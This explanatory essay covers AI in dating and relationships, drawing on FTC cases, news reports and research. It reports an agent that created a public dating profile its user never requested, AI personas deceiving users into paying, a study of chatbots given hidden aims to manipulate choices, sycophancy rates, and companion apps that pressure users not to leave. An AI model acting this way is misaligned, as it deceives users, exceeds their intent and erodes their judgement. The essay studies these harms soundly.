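Dating companies profited from fake profiles well before language models could hold a conversation. Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, used fake profiles of women to persuade men to pay for messages, and simple bots wrote to the men from many of those profiles. The practice became widely known after hackers published the site's data in 2015. The following year, the site's operators settled charges over the fake profiles and poor security with several states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

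Match Group, which owns Match.com, Tinder and OkCupid, could use scammers' messages to sell subscriptions without inventing personas itself. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), scammers accounted for as many as 25–30% of the people who joined Match.com each day. Users had to subscribe to read messages or see who had sent them. When a nonsubscriber received a message, Match automatically emailed them: "You caught his eye and now he's expressed interest in you".

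The FTC alleged that Match sent millions of these notices about accounts it had already flagged as probable frauds. Match held back flagged users' emails to paying subscribers until it had reviewed the sender, but let their emails to non-subscribers through. Between June 2016 and early May 2018, about 4 million such emails reached about 2.25 million people. Match later confirmed that about 88% of the accounts whose messages it had withheld were fraudulent.

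A woman who subscribed before Match finished its review could open the message and find that it came from a scammer. If she subscribed afterwards, she learned that the profile was "unavailable". When people complained, Match told them it did not send misleading notifications and suggested that the member might have temporarily hidden the profile.

Match's own analysis found that between June 2016 and May 2018, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving a notice about a fraudulent contact. Some buyers would have subscribed anyway, so the figure overstates how many sales the notices caused. But the company was tracking the connection, so it is hard to believe that nobody there had noticed the benefit. Match denied the allegations and accused the FTC of misrepresenting internal emails and relying on "cherry-picked data", according to ABC News' *FTC accuses Match.com of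 tricking people into buying paid subscriptions* (2019).

No court decided whether the notices were deceptive. In March 2022, the judge permanently dismissed both claims about the fraudulent contacts, according to the court record on PacerMonitor. He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects web companies from liability for what their users post. The FTC had argued that it was challenging "only Match's own conduct", according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com*. The judge held that the harmful material was the scammer's message and that automatic notices were neutral tools for passing on other people's content, as Advertising Law Updates' *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims* explains. That reasoning fits an automatic email better than it fits a decision to deliver suspect messages only to people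 who had not yet paid. A studio that created its own personas would find it much harder to argue that the content was someone else's.

In August 2025, Match agreed to pay $14 million to settle the rest of the case. The FTC listed the remaining charges as a misleading six-month guarantee, the suspension of customers who disputed bills, and a difficult cancellation process, so the payment was not a penalty for the notices. Match admitted no liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025).

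### What AI changed in cost and scale

Match's notices reached about 45,000 people in an average two weeks, while the personas reached at least 25,000 in the same length of time. By that measure, AI did not make the deception larger, but it did give each person far more attention. The average user of the studio's apps received about 94 messages in two weeks, while Match delivered fewer than two suspect emails per recipient over nearly two years.

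The personas sent almost 170,000 messages a day, a volume that used to require a large staff. Someone typing one message a minute through an eight-hour shift would send 480, so matching the personas would take about 350 people working every day of the week.

Romance-baiting gangs employ large numbers of people. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built up their trust, mostly by following scripts. Senior staff took over only to extract the money. The researchers concluded that software could easily do the scripted work, and found that gangs were already using language models.

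They also tested whether software would do it well. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, but one was an AI. The volunteers reported more trust in the AI, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operator. Those percentages represent only about ten people and four people, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Still, an AI that merely equalled the human operator would appeal to a gang that has to house and guard its workers.

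虎嗅网's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, argues that the main change is that the remaining people no longer maintain relationships, which takes days, and appear only when a user needs proof that someone is there. This explains the studio's economics persuasively but may understate the number of people involved. If the three-to-one ratio held across all the profiles, 4,700 personas would imply nearly 1,600 workers. The number could be far lower, because an app can show the same worker to many users. Anthropic gives neither the number of workers nor the cost of running the apps.

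The technique was not new. The previous August, Anthropic (2025) had reported that someone was running a bot on the messaging app Telegram that wrote dating messages for other scammers. Such schemes have also involved models other than Claude. OpenAI reported that scammers posing as a dating agency had used ChatGPT, according to Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

Total losses from romance scams rose by 38% in a year to nearly $1 billion, according to FBI data in KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. The figures do not show how much of the increase was due to AI. They may also miss many people like Paul, because someone who spends $40 on coins and gives up may conclude that he is bad at dating and never learn that he has anything to report.

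### Why this is the easy case

OkCupid could at least argue that its false scores tested a formula its users relied on, and it told some of them the truth afterwards. The studio had no comparable defence, because it lied for money about the fact that mattered most to its users and had instructions for how to answer anyone who asked. Disclosure would have changed the outcome, since the studio probably wouldn't have tracked suspicious users if it had expected them to stay after learning the truth.

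Unlike the many people who willingly pay for AI companions, the app's users didn't know what they were buying, even if some enjoyed the conversations. The studio could have labeled the same personas as AI and let Paul decide whether they were worth the coins. Laws that require AI to identify itself are aimed at this kind of deception.

Such a label would settle much less if Paul's match were a real woman who wanted to meet him but who, like him, picked each reply from three that a chatbot had drafted. Her interest would be genuine, but the wit that attracted him might not be hers, and daters disagree about how much that matters. Scientific American reports that no studies have shown whether people who use AI this way get more dates. An agent that approaches Paul on her behalf before she has heard of him raises a further difficulty, because she may not yet have any interest for it to represent.

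A ban on fake people would also not affect how an app chooses among real ones. Match's notices were misleading because the company had reason to think the sender was a fraud. Another app could delay telling a user about a real person's message until its software predicted that the user was lonely enough to pay, and the notice would still be true.

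## Personal agents that looked for dates unasked

Unlike the Chinese studio's personas, the agents on MoltMatch, a dating site for AI agents, represented real people, at least one of whom had not asked for this. Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported in February 2026 that Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, had signed up for OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send emails and buy things for its user. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms because he "wanted to explore its capabilities", according to The Star's *Hot bots*, which carries AFP's report. The agent then made him a MoltMatch profile and began screening potential dates.

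The profile described a man who would make a custom AI tool for anyone with a problem and follow it with "a midnight ride to watch the city lights". Luo told AFP he was looking for love, but that the profile did not show who he really was. He had not yet had a match.

### How a broad instruction led to a dating profile

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It is free, runs on the user's own computer and relies on an outside language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Users write to it on WhatsApp or Telegram, as they would to a colleague.

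An ordinary chatbot only replies, whereas OpenClaw also carries out what the model proposes. It sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns an action, such as opening a web page. OpenClaw performs the action and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model treats the task as finished. The user may see none of these steps. The agent can also use the user's email and other accounts if he has connected them.

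Some websites publish instructions for agents to read. Simon Willison, a software developer, showed on his blog how this worked at Moltbook. The owner sent the agent a line telling it to read a file and follow the instructions. The agent signed up and sent back a link, and the owner posted a tweet to prove that the agent was theirs.

ClawHub, a directory of instructions for agents, lists *Molt My Heart*, a set of instructions for a different dating site. It tells the agent to register and then create a profile "for your human". The instructions warn agents to leave out addresses, phone numbers and anything else the person wouldn't want strangers to see, so the agent has to guess what else the person would keep private. A review on ClawHub recommends that users explicitly approve the profile text, swipes and messages.

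AFP did not explain how Luo's agent reached MoltMatch. The simplest explanation is that the agent followed his instruction literally. He had named one site and added "other platforms", and MoltMatch was among the sites that programmers built during the excitement over Moltbook. A human assistant would probably have checked first, because a dating profile shows strangers that someone is single and looking for a partner, while an account on a discussion site reveals much less. Few people would think to mention that difference in an instruction, and Luo had not.

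### Three failures in one profile

Luo did not know that he was on a dating site. OkCupid and LinkedIn knew about the steering when their users did not, but in Luo's case perhaps nobody knew. The steering was covert only because the agent did not report back to him, which it could have done in a one-line message.

The profile also misdescribed him, which a message alone would not have fixed. It may have emphasized building AI tools because an assistant learns about its user mostly from the tasks he gives it. Luo needed to see the text before anyone else did. Hinge applies that rule even to friends and family, who know the user far better than any agent does. Its Friend's Take feature lets them write or record something for a user's profile, but the user reviews every contribution and chooses up to three to display, according to Fullerton (2026), in *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)*.

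The people Luo's agent screened had a separate complaint, because he could not consent for them. MoltMatch was open about being a site for agents, so anyone who knowingly sent an agent there had accepted that a machine would assess them. But someone whose agent had enrolled her without asking, as Luo's had enrolled him, had not agreed to this. If Luo's agent rejected her, neither of them would learn of it. Her agent might also have told his a lot about her. An audit of another matchmaking skill on ClawHub warned that brokering a match could pass sensitive information, some of it inferred, to another agent or platform.

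People may also be less willing to use agents when they know the other side is using one too. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites research in which people tended to hand decisions to a language model when they had not been told that their opponent was one. Disclosure could therefore affect how many people send an agent, as well as how they respond to one.

### A model who had no agent

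AFP also looked at the most popular profiles on Moltmatch.xyz, a version of the site built by the company Nectar AI. The third "most wanted" profile was "June Wu", with nine matches. Its photographs showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. She told AFP that she felt very vulnerable because she had not consented, and that she wanted the profile taken down.

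Her case is less like Luo's than it first appears. Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used Chong's photos. He pointed out that agents on the site could only swipe, match, message and tip. *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the use of the photos to OpenClaw in an AI-generated summary, but AFP's reporting does not support that.

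If Chun is right, this was ordinary impersonation, except that an agent did the swiping and replying. Checking that the owner controlled an X account would not have helped, because the impersonator did control one. The site was probably small, since nine matches were enough for third place, but that did little to reassure Chong, who had never used it.

### Matchmakers that admit a machine is choosing

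Other dating services in 2026 tell users from the start that software will pick their partners. Known, the app that Marie Lansley tried in San Francisco, replaces swiping with a voice interview of about 30 minutes, according to *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026). At one Known event, guests received envelopes revealing whom the AI had paired them with, the South China Morning Post reported.

Known's AI chooses the match and explains it in a written summary, which is more than most dating apps offer. But Lansley would have had to pay to meet the man, so Known had a reason to make the summary persuasive. The summary did not show her whom the AI had passed over, or whether the reasons it gave had actually produced the match.

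Justin McLeod, Hinge's founder, left the company at the end of 2025 to start Overtone, which he calls a service and "not a dating app". *Hinge's CEO says dating isn't something people should leave up to AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that, while still at Hinge, he had said AI could act as a coach or matchmaker but would never automate dating altogether. When he left, Overtone's press release promised "AI and voice tools" for connecting people more thoughtfully, according to Fortune (2025), but gave few details.

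McLeod has since set a clearer limit on AI's role, writing in a post quoted by DatingNews (2026) that it should stand "behind us, not between us". Overtone's AI would choose whom to introduce, and the two people would do their own talking. He also promised no "opaque, algorithmic feeds". By August 2026, Overtone had raised $18 million, some of it from Hinge's owner, Match Group, and planned to launch in a few places later that year, Fullerton reported. McLeod had not explained how the AI would choose or what members would learn about the reasons for its choices. A service that makes one introduction at a time can be more opaque than a feed, because a feed lets users compare several people and notice a pattern.

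Singapore's government has been more specific about its method. FirstDate, its pilot for government workers aged 21 to 35, uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm and presents one match at a time, according to *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (Fullerton, 2026). Users sign in with their national digital identity, which would make a profile like "June Wu" much harder to create.

The algorithm, probably the one Hinge advertises, needs no AI. In the usual version for men and women, each man proposes to the woman he ranks highest. Each woman provisionally keeps her best proposal and rejects the others. Rejected men propose to their next choice, and this continues until no rejected man has anyone left to ask.

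A user who knows the algorithm may still not know what decided her match. Suppose Omar ranks Mei above Nadia, and Raj ranks Nadia above Mei. Mei prefers Raj, and Nadia prefers Omar. If the men propose, Omar gets Mei and Raj gets Nadia, so both men get their first choice and both women their second. If the women propose, Mei gets Raj and Nadia gets Omar, so the women get their first choice instead. Both results are stable, meaning that no two people would both leave their partners for each other, so whoever decides which side proposes also decides who gets their favourite.

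Like Hinge, FirstDate has to estimate how users would rank people they have never met. Fullerton does not report how it does this, which side proposes, or whether users receive reasons for a match. He thinks the government's aim is to raise the birth rate, which users may not share. Tokyo's official dating app had led to at least 285 marriages since September 2024, but some of those couples might have met without it.

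### Agents that go on simulated dates

MoltMatch's agents dealt with each other on their users' behalf. Researchers have tested the more ambitious idea that agents could imitate two people closely enough to predict whether the pair would get on.

*Love First, Know Later* simulates speed dates by having two language models play the couple while a third rates their conversation. The researchers tested the simulation on records of 8,378 four-minute dates between 552 people, held from 2002 to 2004. The best version scored a matched pair above an unmatched pair about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, achieved 61% using information collected before the dates. On a second measure, which balances false alarms against missed matches, the simulation scored 0.67 and logistic regression 0.66. The simulated conversations therefore added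 almost nothing to what a method that needs far less computing could find.

A second test used 170 couples who had each answered 54 questions about trust, conflict and shared values. The agents acted out crises, such as a job offer 2,000 miles away, and the observer model rated each couple's likelihood of divorce. It correctly distinguished married from divorced couples in about 92% of comparisons, but logistic regression on the questionnaire answers alone was almost perfect. The observer was also given the questionnaire answers, so its score does not show how much the simulated crises contributed.

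The researchers also prove that the method converges on the best stable set of couples as the agents behave more like the real people. The proof assumes that a few critical moments decide a relationship and that people act consistently in them. It also assumes that there is only one stable set of couples, which is true if each pair has a single shared score, but not for people like Omar and Mei, who rank each other differently. The proof cannot establish how closely today's models imitate people, and the speed-dating result casts doubt on that.

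In *RELATE-Sim*, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied couples who were already together. They turned each partner's questionnaire answers into a 200- to 300-word description and gave it to an agent. A third program, the "Scene Master", put the two agents through turning points such as a relocation or a talk about exclusivity. At each decision it offered one agent three or four actions, and after each scene it estimated the couple's commitment. The researchers ran the simulation five times per couple and took the most common prediction.

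They then checked the predictions against whether 101 real couples had stayed together two years later. The simulation was right about 65 couples. A model given only the descriptions was right about 49, no better than chance. The gain was about 16 percentage points, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 29.

This is better evidence for simulation than the speed-dating result, but the comparison was easy. If 65 of the 101 couples had stayed together, a program that always predicted success would have done equally well. The researchers also didn't report how a simple statistical model would perform on the original questionnaires, a comparison in which the method in *Love First, Know Later* did poorly. The questionnaires came from a study of substance use, so better information about the relationships might improve the predictions.

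Yue and colleagues state that RELATE-Sim is not a matchmaking algorithm, but they imagine a platform where one user's agent goes through the same scenes with a pool of potential partners. At the accuracy achieved so far, such a platform would wrongly reject many people. A woman's agent could fail a simulated argument about money with a man's agent, and the platform would then never introduce the two people. *Love First, Know Later* proposes letting users watch their agents' conversations and correct them. That would help her notice if her agent misrepresented her, but she might have to watch hundreds of simulated dates to do so.

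### Who is answerable

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, told AFP that agents make it hard to establish liability because it can be unclear whether an agent misbehaved "because it was not well designed" or because its user told it to. Luo's messages to his agent should largely settle that question in his case. He says he asked it to join platforms and never mentioned dating.

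Luo bears some responsibility for giving a vague instruction to software that could act on it. One of OpenClaw's maintainers had warned that the project was far too dangerous for people who could not run a command line, and Luo, as a computer science student, could probably have expected some surprises. But nobody could reasonably expect him to rule out every kind of website in advance, and he gained nothing from the result.

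OpenClaw's developers could have made the agent ask before opening an account or publishing anything in its user's name. Constant requests for approval would be tiresome, and users can remove them from open-source software. Still, a developer can limit the requests to acts that are public or hard to undo, and creating a dating profile is both.

The company that supplied the language model has less excuse here than it would have had with the studio's fake personas, because the facts that made that role-play a fraud were outside the conversations. Luo's agent presumably had access to both his instruction and the dating site's sign-up steps, so a better-trained model could have detected the gap between them and asked him. AFP did not identify the model.

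Carljoe Javier, of the Philippine non-profit Data and AI Ethics PH, objected that even computer scientists do not understand how an AI makes its decisions. That makes it harder to explain why Luo's agent chose MoltMatch, but a site can require confirmation from its users without knowing how their agents work.

The dating site, MoltMatch, was in the best position to prevent the harm. Whatever model or agent a visitor used, its operators knew that the site was publishing a dating profile of a real person. They could have required that person to read and approve the profile first. Luo's surprise implies either that the site had no such step or that his agent could complete it for him.

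If Chun's account is correct, whoever used Chong's photographs is mainly to blame in her case. Chong had no agent to instruct or settings to change, so she depended on the site to check whose face it was displaying and to remove the profile when she objected. AFP asked Nectar AI, Moltmatch.xyz and X for comment and received no response.

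## Chatbot advice on existing relationships

A chatbot that only gives advice can't open a dating profile the way Jack Luo's agent did, but it can still affect people who have never used it, because users ask about their partners, relatives and friends. Suppose Leila has quarrelled with her brother Sam over their mother's care. She tells a chatbot that Sam has cancelled two visits and asks what to do. The chatbot suggests that he is avoiding responsibility and drafts a cool reply, which she sends. She left out that she had told him his visits were no help. Sam would have mentioned it, but the chatbot had only her account, and he doesn't know she consulted it.

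Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% were requests for personal guidance, and roughly one in eight of those concerned relationships.

### A chatbot with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 participants that tested whether a chatbot with a concealed goal could change people's choices. Each participant considered three hypothetical situations, either all financial or all emotional. The emotional ones were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend, and criticism at work.

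Each situation came with four possible responses. In the emotional situations, the best response was to tackle the problem and seek support from others. The three harmful responses were to withdraw, vent without trying to solve anything, and take all the blame. Participants rated all four responses on a ten-point scale, talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

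The neutral version had instructions to help the user. A second version earned 100 points for moving the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the others and none for the best option. A third had the same aim plus a list of established manipulation techniques, such as charm and guilt trips. All three had the user's personality test results.

The main outcome was how often participants switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

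| Chatbot | Emotional: to harmful | Emotional: to best | Financial: to harmful | Financial: to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Hidden aim and techniques | 41.5% | 13.0% | 59.6% | 4.4% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different financial figures for harmful switches (35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the second version), but the emotional figures match. The list of techniques made almost no difference, so a company would not need expertise in psychology to steer people this way.

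Few participants in the emotional situations seemed to notice the manipulation. In comments afterwards, 8.1% and 9.7% of people in the two groups with a manipulative chatbot mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 2.5% of those with the neutral one, a difference that chance could explain. In the financial situations, the shares were 13.2% and 28.9%, compared with none. But the researchers never asked directly about hidden motives, so some people may have been suspicious without mentioning it. Each group had only about 39 people, so the emotional percentages reflect just a few individuals.

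The trial also used invented situations, so nobody risked losing a friend. Leila has known Sam all her life and might reject a suggestion that didn't fit him, but her anger might also make her more likely to accept it. The trial shows that a chatbot can succeed in pursuing a hidden aim, but it is not evidence that any commercial chatbot has one.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

A chatbot can also favour one side because it tends to agree with whoever is typing. Researchers call this sycophancy when it is excessive. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. It included only posts whose writers had been voted in the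 wrong, 2,000 in total. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

On more general requests for advice, humans endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be the average gap in percentage points across the two tests, because a percentage increase from the Reddit voters' rate of zero is undefined. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of users on the general questions, counting only replies that took a clear side. The median model took a clear side in only about 885 of 3,027 cases.

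A chatbot could agree with Leila simply because she was right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a stricter test, which presents the same conflict from each person's perspective and checks whether the model clears both people of blame. A chatbot that failed this test could tell both Leila and Sam, in separate conversations, that they had done nothing wrong.

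Claude, one of the newer models, was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations that Anthropic examined, but in 25% of those about relationships. Sometimes it agreed, based only on the user's account, that the other person was in the wrong. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to. Users challenged Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when challenged.

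Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations that reproduced this pressure. In a test on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The test began with real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, so it does not measure the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic also changed much else between the two models and could not say how much the new training contributed. Another Claude model graded the responses, and it may share some of the same blind spots.

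### What a flattering answer does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns, randomly assigning each person a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot disapproved. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after endorsement, compared with 75% after disapproval.

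These results come from comparing flattery with criticism, so they cannot show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. The researchers considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as agreement.

Later experiments include some of the missing comparisons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,099 people in which a flattering chatbot did not lead them to blame the other person more than a neutral one did, or make them worse at considering that person's perspective. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the results are evidence against the idea that a single flattering conversation turns people against each other.

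Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared people who had a chatbot with people who did not. The 1,500 participants faced economic decisions, such as how much money to share with another person, and first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than similar people without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the advice would push them further apart. A chatbot told to flatter more brought people together less, but still did not drive them apart.

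Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learned something from the arguments and allowed for the bias. That may not work as well in a quarrel. In the economic tasks, the chatbot had a full description of the problem and could add useful facts, whereas Leila's chatbot lacked the most important fact. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot biased towards its user is worse than no chatbot. The researchers also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that the average model was about as sycophantic as theirs, with no upward trend over time.

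Warning people about flattery seems to do little. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation. The simplest banner, which said only that the chatbot was AI, had no detectable effect. Two stronger ones warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could harm relationships. Both lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but neither reliably made them more willing to repair the quarrel or less sure that they were right. The trial could have missed a small benefit. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a reply had the same influence whether they told people it came from an AI or from a person.

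One explanation is that a general warning gives Leila nothing to correct. When OkCupid told users their true match scores, it replaced a wrong number with the right one. A banner about flattery doesn't show Leila which sentence was mistaken or what Sam would have said. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, before endorsing a user's view, chatbots could instead ask questions that help the user think the situation through.

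### When AI drafts the message

Advice reaches the other person most directly when the chatbot writes the message. In 2023, Hohenstein and colleagues tested an early form of this in two randomised experiments on "smart replies", the short responses that messaging software offers for a user to tap. The suggestions made conversations faster and more positive, and partners felt closer and considered each other more cooperative. But people thought less of a partner they suspected of using smart replies.

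The suspicion could be mistaken, so someone who had typed every word might suffer from it too. It also gives users a reason to hide the help they get, as Clara Sullivan's refusal to answer AI-written messages would. More is at stake with a drafted apology than with a tapped "Sounds great!". Sam might read remorse in it that Leila doesn't feel. Or she might feel remorse that she has never managed to put into words, and he would learn something true from the draft.

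### Chatbots, loneliness and time with people

Chatbots may also affect relationships by taking up time or by changing what people expect from each other. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

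In the trial's best-known result, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with others and depended more on the chatbot. The time they spent using it was not randomly assigned. The researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, but someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes could be due to the season.

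The differences between the assigned versions were very small. Voice users were a little less lonely than text users, and people assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own. Even these comparisons are not purely randomised, because they adjust for time spent with ChatGPT, which depended on the version.

Stronger evidence comes from the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. Afterwards, users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They did not spend less time with people, but they had come to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people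 in their lives. The researchers' analysis suggests that this comparison made human company less satisfying. The effect is small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make it act more or less eager for a relationship with the user. The eager-acting versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Users of the eager-acting versions were about 6 points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended, but the month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. These randomised trials are evidence that a chatbot's manner affects people's attachment to it and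 their satisfaction with human company. The link with spending less time among people is still only a correlation.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, try to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the users, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye, although the abstract calls these "real farewells".

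In five apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, others implied that the companion would suffer, and a few described physically holding the user back. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used emotional pressure, so a companion app can evidently operate without it.

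The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly assigned the companion's reply to the goodbye. When it replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it said it had one more thing to say before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also worked, but less well. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite.

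Recognising the tactic may offer some protection. The HBS AI Institute, summarising this research in 2026, reports that curiosity was less likely to make people stay when they perceived an intent to manipulate them. A user can also correct a decision about leaving more easily than a judgement about her own conduct, because she already knows what she wants to do.

An extra minute and a half takes little time away from family, and the experiment did not measure time with other people. Someone who says goodbye to an AI companion several times a day could lose more time, but users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations across the three sets that De Freitas and colleagues examined.

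### Steering that nobody intended

An audit of replies cannot show whether a company wrote the farewell tactic into its instructions or the model picked it up in training, although the replies look deliberate and companion apps earn more when people stay longer. It is well understood how a model can pick up flattery in training. Developers adjust models towards replies that people rate highly, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return. Training for approval can therefore produce a model that flatters users even if the developer did not intend it.

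This pressure may have a limit. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best.

This kind of steering can be covert, as it was with Luo's agent, even if nobody planned it. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Leila, too, would believe she had got an outside opinion, when the chatbot had mostly reworded her own. Philosophers dispute whether manipulation requires intent, and so whether this counts as manipulation, but she would be equally misinformed either way.

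A developer's responsibility changes once it has measured the problem, because until then it may know no more than its users. When Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of relationship conversations, it learned something important that the users having those conversations did not know. It published the figure and trained its models to do better, which is much more than most of the companies in the earlier cases did. But few users will read a research post, and Sam will not see anything Anthropic tells Leila.

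### The case for asking a chatbot

Some of the same experiments show how such advice could help. Letters in the study by Cheng and colleagues contained more apologies after a critical reply, so a chatbot that disagrees with users might end some quarrels sooner. In the emotional situations tested by Sabour and colleagues, users of the neutral chatbot switched to the best response more than twice as often as to a harmful one. Neither study had a group without a chatbot, so some participants might have improved on their first thoughts by themselves.

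Reconciliation isn't always the right goal. In the invented conflicts that Cheng and colleagues used, Reddit voters had judged the user to be at fault, but nobody established who was to blame in the 800 real ones. A woman whose partner reads her messages and blames her for his temper may need to hear that it is not her fault. A chatbot trained to see both sides of every conflict could talk her into staying. It can't verify her account or hear her partner's, but it could still explain what controlling behaviour looks like and where to find help, without judging him. She may also have nobody else to ask. Anthropic found that some people had turned to Claude on serious matters because they could not reach or afford a professional. None of these trials measured whether a chatbot helps anyone leave an abusive partner, so this part of the case relies on argument alone.

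Chatbots can also encourage people to spend time with others. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the text version of ChatGPT suggested social activities in about 15% of its messages and mentioned the value of human connection in about 23%, according to an automated classifier. The researchers did not report whether anyone took the advice.

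## Whether hidden nudges respect autonomy, and what disclosure changes

When a dating app ranks one man above another, its user can still reject both, and someone flattered by a chatbot can still ignore it. Defenders of nudging start from this freedom. Critics answer that nudges can undermine a person's autonomy, her capacity to act on her own reasons and values, even when every option stays open. The debate began with governments that nudge people towards healthier food or bigger pensions, but much of it applies to companies that steer relationships.

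### Thaler and Sunstein's case

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a law professor, made the case for nudging in their 2008 book *Nudge*. One of their main examples, as Bovens (2008) explains in *The Ethics of Nudge*, is a school cafeteria. Students tend to take food that comes early in the line and sits at eye level, and the manager has to put something there. If she chooses fruit, students eat better, and anyone who wants a cream puff can still take one. The argument runs roughly like this:

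1. Someone has to arrange the options, and any arrangement influences what people choose.
2. Some arrangements leave people better off than others, by their own standards.
3. An arrangement that keeps every option open and easy to choose forces nobody.
4. So a planner may pick an arrangement that helps people, provided she would be willing to defend it in public.

The condition at the end is the publicity test, which Thaler and Sunstein took from the philosopher John Rawls. It requires officials to be "happy to reveal both their methods and their motives" (quoted in Ivanković and Engelen, 2019, *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*).

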